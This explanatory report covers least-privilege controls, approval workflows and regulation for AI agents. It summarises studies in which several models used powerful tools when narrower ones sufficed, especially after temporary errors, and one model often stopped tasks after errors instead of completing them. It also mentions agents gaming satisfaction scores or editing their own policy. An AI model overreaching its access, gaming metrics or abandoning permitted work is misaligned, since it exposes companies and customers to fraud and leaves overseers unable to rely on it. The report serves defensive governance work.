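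An agent may use its broadest permission when a narrower one would do. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three limited tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The limited tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

Six of the models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the limited ones. The rates ranged from below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Errors made the models more likely to do this. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but used one in 13 more after trying one limited tool and in 35 more after trying two.

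When a company removes an agent's permissions, it is safer to remove the broad ones first. An agent that loses a narrow tool may try a broader one instead, as it might after a temporary error, although a permanent refusal isn't quite the same.

General safety training didn't reliably stop models from using powerful tools unnecessarily. In one test, it made a Qwen model much more likely to refuse harmful requests, but the model's unnecessary use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

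Elastic least privilege assumes that an agent will choose cheaper permissions if it can see their cost. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested part of that idea in October. They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. Every limited tool failed on the first call and worked on the second. The results for Qwen3.5-397B were:

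| What the model received | Powerful tool before trying all limited ones | Powerful tool at any point | Task completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Access labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Irrelevant labels giving response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

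The access labels halved early use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it, since the model tried each limited tool once and then used a powerful one. The instruction prevented more of these cases, probably because it told the model to retry at the same level. Labels and instructions are easy to add, so a company might as well use both. But this model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, and only removing the tool would prevent that entirely.

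Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools, but with ordinary instructions it completed only 19.9% of tasks. It usually tried each limited tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The company should want this behavior for a payout change, but for a delivery question it would create needless work for employees.

Training can also reduce an agent's use of unnecessary access. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks with a penalty for using more access than each task required. In 2,896 attempts at 500 new tasks, the rate of excessive use fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. However, they chose the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that run completed 97.6% of attempts safely, while the other two completed about 86% safely. Tu and Tu still recommend permission checks and sandboxes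 alongside the training.

All these models have successors, so the company should run its own test. It could give the agent one tool that looks up a single order and another that searches all customers, make the lookup fail once, and count how often the agent uses the search.

### What Microsoft and AWS offer

Microsoft sells many of the tools for managing agent identities. Its Entra Agent ID service became generally available in April 2026, according to *Control 2.26*, a guide that relates Microsoft's controls to US financial rules. Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities* reports that new agents built with Copilot Studio get an identity automatically. Administrators can see which permissions each agent has and when it signed in.

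Every agent also needs a human sponsor, and Microsoft can alert the company when the sponsor leaves or changes jobs. Administrators can bundle permissions into packages that require approval and expire. In July 2026, Microsoft began adding two services for agents to some of its business subscriptions, according to its *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026). One of them, Conditional Access, lets a company set conditions for an agent to sign in.

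Administrators can't lift some limits on agents. Microsoft blocks agents from many powerful roles in Entra, and neither users nor administrators can consent to those permissions for an agent. This should prevent a tired administrator from giving an agent control over all user accounts. The block doesn't determine who may change a customer's payout account, because the company's payment service controls that permission.

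AWS put more emphasis on checking individual actions in its December 2025 announcements. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) describes a new policy feature for the AgentCore platform. The feature, then in preview, runs outside the agent's code and blocks unauthorised actions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) reports that the platform's identity service also gained support for custom claims, which are extra facts attached to a credential. A company might use one to tie a credential to a single customer's case.

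These products help a company list permissions and enforce limits, but somebody still has to decide which permissions the agent needs. At the 2026 RSAC security conference, Microsoft also promoted automated enforcement of least privilege. Before turning on such a feature, the company should check whether it removes permissions merely because they are unused. If it does, the permission to freeze payouts needs an exception.

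## Who may change the rules and what regulators expect

Letting the agent keep its permission to freeze payouts requires a policy exception, which somebody has to approve. Higher refund limits and new models need approval too. Even well-supported changes can go wrong if one hurried administrator enters them in a settings page, so a company also needs rules for how its policy is changed. Regulators also have views on who should oversee AI systems, but only some of these are law.

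### From proposal to policy

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes to an agent by risk:

| Risk | Examples | What the change needs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor prompt wording, logging settings | Automated tests |
| Medium | New tool integrations, restructured prompts, model parameters | Automated tests and a colleague's review |
| High | More autonomy, new categories of tool, a different model, changed guardrails | Automated tests and approval from several people, including the technical lead and the business owner |

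The tests always come first, so nobody spends time reviewing a change that fails them.

Raising the refund limit from €50 to €80 belongs in the high-risk group because it gives the agent more autonomy. Changes in wording are harder to classify. Changing the instructions from "refund if the photograph shows damage" to "refund if the customer reports damage", for example, removes a check. AWS reserves the low-risk group for edits that can't materially alter the agent's behaviour, but the company may only discover that an edit does so by testing it. If the tests show different tool calls, the change should move up a group.

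The higher refund limit could become policy like this:

1. A customer-service supervisor writes down the old rule, the new rule and the reason for the change.
2. An auditor attaches the evidence, including the error rate in a random sample of past refunds and its upper bound.
3. The product team writes the rule, tests it, and states what would end the trial and how to reverse the change.
4. The head of customer service, the technical lead and the security team sign that exact text.
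5. The gateway loads the new version, which has a number and an expiry date, and adds the number to every trace.

If anyone edits the text after step 4, the signatures no longer count, just as an approved payout change can't run with a different account number.

AWS recommends reversing a change automatically if quality falls past a set threshold after release, and testing the reversal procedure every quarter. For refunds, restoring the old limit protects later payments but doesn't recover earlier ones. Automatic reversal should never loosen a rule. If the company measures quality by the share of cases the agent completes, an emergency block on refunds would lower that share, and the software might remove the block during a fraud.

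A large change can also avoid scrutiny if it is made in small steps. Five increases of €6 would take the limit from €50 to €80, and each might look minor. The company should therefore compare every proposal with the last version that went through a full review.

### Who signs

Each role has a reason not to decide alone:

| Role | Part in the change | Reason not to decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner, here the head of customer service | Accepts the risk and signs | The department saves time when fewer refunds wait |
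| Product team | Writes and tests the rule; its technical lead signs | It would be checking its own work |
| Security team | Looks for new routes to fraud and signs | It takes the blame for fraud but doesn't bear the cost of delays |
| Auditor | Supplies the evidence and later checks that the rule in force matches the signed one | An auditor who approved the change would be auditing their own decision |

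The business owner's conflict of interest can be expensive. Suppose customer service pays for reviews and the payments team pays for wrong refunds. If the company stops reviewing 600 refunds a month, at €2 per review, customer service saves €1,200. If 5% of those refunds are wrong, the wrong ones average €65, and reviewers would have stopped 90% of them, the payments team loses €1,755. The company is €555 a month worse off, but customer service, which proposed the change, looks more efficient.

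The security team has the opposite incentive and might refuse every request to loosen the rules. It should have to explain each refusal in writing, and the business owner should be able to appeal to a senior manager.

An agent can usefully draft a new rule, but it should never be able to approve one or edit the company's stored policy, because it could then remove every later approval requirement. Recital 73 of the EU's AI Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The agent also shouldn't choose which refunds the auditor examines, or write the only summary of them.

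A company with five employees can't fill all these roles separately, but it can still require a second person's signature for any loosening.

### Urgent restrictions

AWS classifies changes to guardrails as high-risk, whether they tighten or loosen the guardrails. Taken literally, this means an employee who notices a series of fraudulent payout changes at 2 a.m. would have to wake the business owner for approval before blocking more of them. AWS also warns that teams bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies.

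The on-call team should be able to immediately impose any restriction on a list agreed in advance. It might lower the refund limit, hold all payout changes or revoke one of the agent's credentials. The company needs to choose the list carefully because some restrictions do harm. Switching off the whole agent, for example, would also stop it from freezing payments to a thief.

Lifting a restriction counts as loosening and should need the usual signatures, even if it only restores the previous rule, because the incident may have shown that the rule was wrong. Each restriction should also have a review date.

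Software can help decide whether a change loosens the rules. Progent's solver compares an agent's old and new permissions. A similar comparison could flag a change for full review if any call that used to wait for approval or fail would now run. This test would miss some changes, since a new model may propose different calls under the same rules.

When an approver is away and nobody answers, AWS suggests that low-risk changes could go through automatically, while riskier ones pass to a backup approver. If a change would loosen a rule, even slightly, the safer default is to keep the old rule until someone signs off.

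### Settings that users can't override

A signed policy achieves little if employees can switch off permission checks on their own computers, as many Claude Code users did. Codex and Claude Code both let administrators set central limits that employees can't lift.

The company should lock the settings that protect other people, such as the sandbox, logging and the rule for payout changes. Employees should still be free to add their own restrictions. If someone needs an exception for one task, an administrator can grant it with an expiry date.

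Administrators can be careless too, and their mistakes affect everyone. Changes to central settings should therefore go through the same process as other policy changes, and the software should reject any change that loosens them unless at least two administrators have signed it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is binding law, but its human oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and certain AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that refunds broken lamps probably falls outside both groups, but it could count as high-risk if the company also let it assess whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

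The duties also don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act after technical standards and national enforcement arrangements fell behind schedule. The oversight requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

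The Act separates *providers*, which develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, from *deployers*, which use it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
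- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it operates. It doesn't require a person to approve every action. The closest it comes is a rule for remote biometric identification, under which a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. That rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if the law considers it disproportionate.

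Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. Li and colleagues found that people who feel confident that they can perceive AI's risks can still miss an attack.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who isn't allowed to refuse a request would probably lack that authority. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The duty to suspend use is another reason to let the on-call team stop an agent. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

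Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months of logs is too little for some threshold decisions. At 500 payout changes a month, it covers only 3,000 changes. Even if none of them were fraudulent, the true fraud rate could be as high as 0.1%, more than four times the rate at which a good reviewer is worth the cost.

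The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to have a written plan for monitoring them throughout their lifetime. Providers must collect and analyse performance data, some of which may come from deployers, to check that their systems still meet the Act's requirements. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template, three months before the first oversight duties begin. Article 72 does not specify how a deployer should use the data to revise a refund limit.

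### What British regulators expect

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has published guidance on AI instead of new rules. *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

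Existing rules still bind financial firms. On 24 November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains that a bank can't pass these obligations to a software supplier or a model.

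The October paper's division of roles resembles the one for refund limits. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that the board sets the firm's risk appetite and should regularly receive information on outcomes. As good practice, senior managers own the risks in their areas from the design stage. They needn't know every technical detail, but they must understand enough to challenge decisions. Compliance, risk and audit staff need the expertise to challenge decisions too, and the authority to intervene.

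National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI. Others had deployed tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to raise problems. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* adds that some firms didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

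The FCA also warns firms not to rely too heavily on people stepping in. If people repeatedly have to prevent the same bad outcome, the firm should consider changing the model or how the model is used. For example, if the payments team refuses the same forged bank letter every week, the company should add a check for it to the gateway. The FCA recommends that firms consider negotiating a right to notice of model updates. Without notice, a company may not know that it has a high-risk change to review.

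Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. A bank that restored a customer's payout account just before a payment might therefore have to report the incident, even though nobody lost money.

In a survey that the FCA and the Bank of England published in October, 80% of the 105 British financial firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Controls on data risks before deployment were more common than continuing monitoring, which suggests that many firms may lack the data to revise their approval thresholds. These answers describe only the participating firms.

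For a British company that sells lamps, consumer law matters more than the FCA's rules. The Competition and Markets Authority updated its guidance on customer-facing agents on 30 October. According to Legal 500's summary, businesses should train and test agents to respect consumer rights, and humans should oversee them regularly. Businesses should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this could affect the customers' decisions. The guidance explains existing law, which applies to the company even if another business supplies the agent.

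### What human review costs

Arguments for less human approval often rest on its cost. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding on the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70–75% of those costs, while tokens, the units of text that AI suppliers charge for, made up 20–25%.

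The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which presents it as the firm's own experience and gives no sample or method. McKinsey writes that token costs "frequently" fall in that range for such a task, and that they are significant for work such as generating code. The percentages exclude fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent, so oversight is a smaller share of the total cost.

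McKinsey would expect experts to review 10–20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. If experts reviewed the same share of customer service runs, one review would cost roughly 14 to 38 times as much as the tokens for one run. Reviewing fewer runs would then save far more than switching to a cheaper model.

But a high percentage doesn't show that a company reviews too much. If oversight is 75% of variable costs and tokens are the rest, halving token prices raises oversight's share to about 86% with no extra reviews. The percentage also leaves out the losses that reviewers prevent, which a company needs to know to judge whether the reviewers are worth paying.

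Heavy oversight can still allow large savings. In McKinsey's illustrative example of opening a bank account, five to seven agents do the work and two to four teams of people oversee them. The total cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30.

### Should the law require approval?

The best argument for human sign-off on every consequential action is accountability. If a customer's money goes to a thief, the customer can ask a named employee why they allowed it. Without that employee, the supplier, the product team and the administrator can blame one another. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that companies must name the responsible person and let them stop the agent without penalty. Cognizant, an IT services company, designs its internal agents to require sign-off based on criteria such as legal review, regulation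 and ethics. Pan criticizes excessive approvals but accepts that accountability may require a checkpoint even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

A legal commentary published by Mondaq argues that clicking "approve" isn't accountability if the employee lacks the time, context or expertise to judge the request. When a system is right 99.7% of the time, doubting any single output can feel irrational, and the commentary argues that training won't change this. It recommends random checks outside the normal queue, clear procedures for stopping an agent, and audits that look for right answers reached for the wrong reasons.

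Later review can reveal patterns that nobody would see in single requests. For example, an agent that aims for high satisfaction scores may learn to avoid difficult conversations instead of solving customers' problems. But later review can't recover a payment to a thief, so this approach also needs firm limits on what the agent can do alone.

Others would have software review the actions and people handle the exceptions. The Mondaq commentary points out that agents can produce logs faster than any team can read them. Cognizant's Babak Hodjat describes agents that check other agents' work and call in a person for particular transactions. Anthropic's test supports this approach, since its reviewing model stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. In the TechTarget article, industry analyst Fern Halper warns that in the longer term, junior staff who no longer handle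 ordinary cases won't learn enough to resolve the hard ones. A company could reduce this problem by having employees work through some ordinary cases without the agent.

Anthropic wants governments to ensure that people can intervene, rather than require approval of every action, and its later figures strengthen the case for this approach. Users who approve nearly every request would satisfy a law that counted approvals, whether or not they read the requests. If the law accepted only human approvals, companies would also have to keep asking people even where a reviewing model catches more than they do.

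Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, and its evidence comes largely from coding, where developers can undo many mistakes. Its argument is therefore much stronger against requiring approval for every action than against requiring it for a few dangerous ones. A required signature is also easier to inspect than an ability to intervene, which a company might claim to have just because it has a dashboard, even if nobody watches it.

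Utah's staged prescription pilots show that a legal requirement for human approval doesn't have to be permanent. Hossain and colleagues found that approvals improved when they gave reviewers more information about each request.

The AI Act is already close to Anthropic's position, because it mostly requires that people be able to intervene. The better additions would be mandatory approval for a short list of actions whose harm is severe and hard to reverse, and evidence that reviewers can recognise that harm. For payout changes, a company would have to show the payments team's signature and the share of planted frauds that the team refuses.
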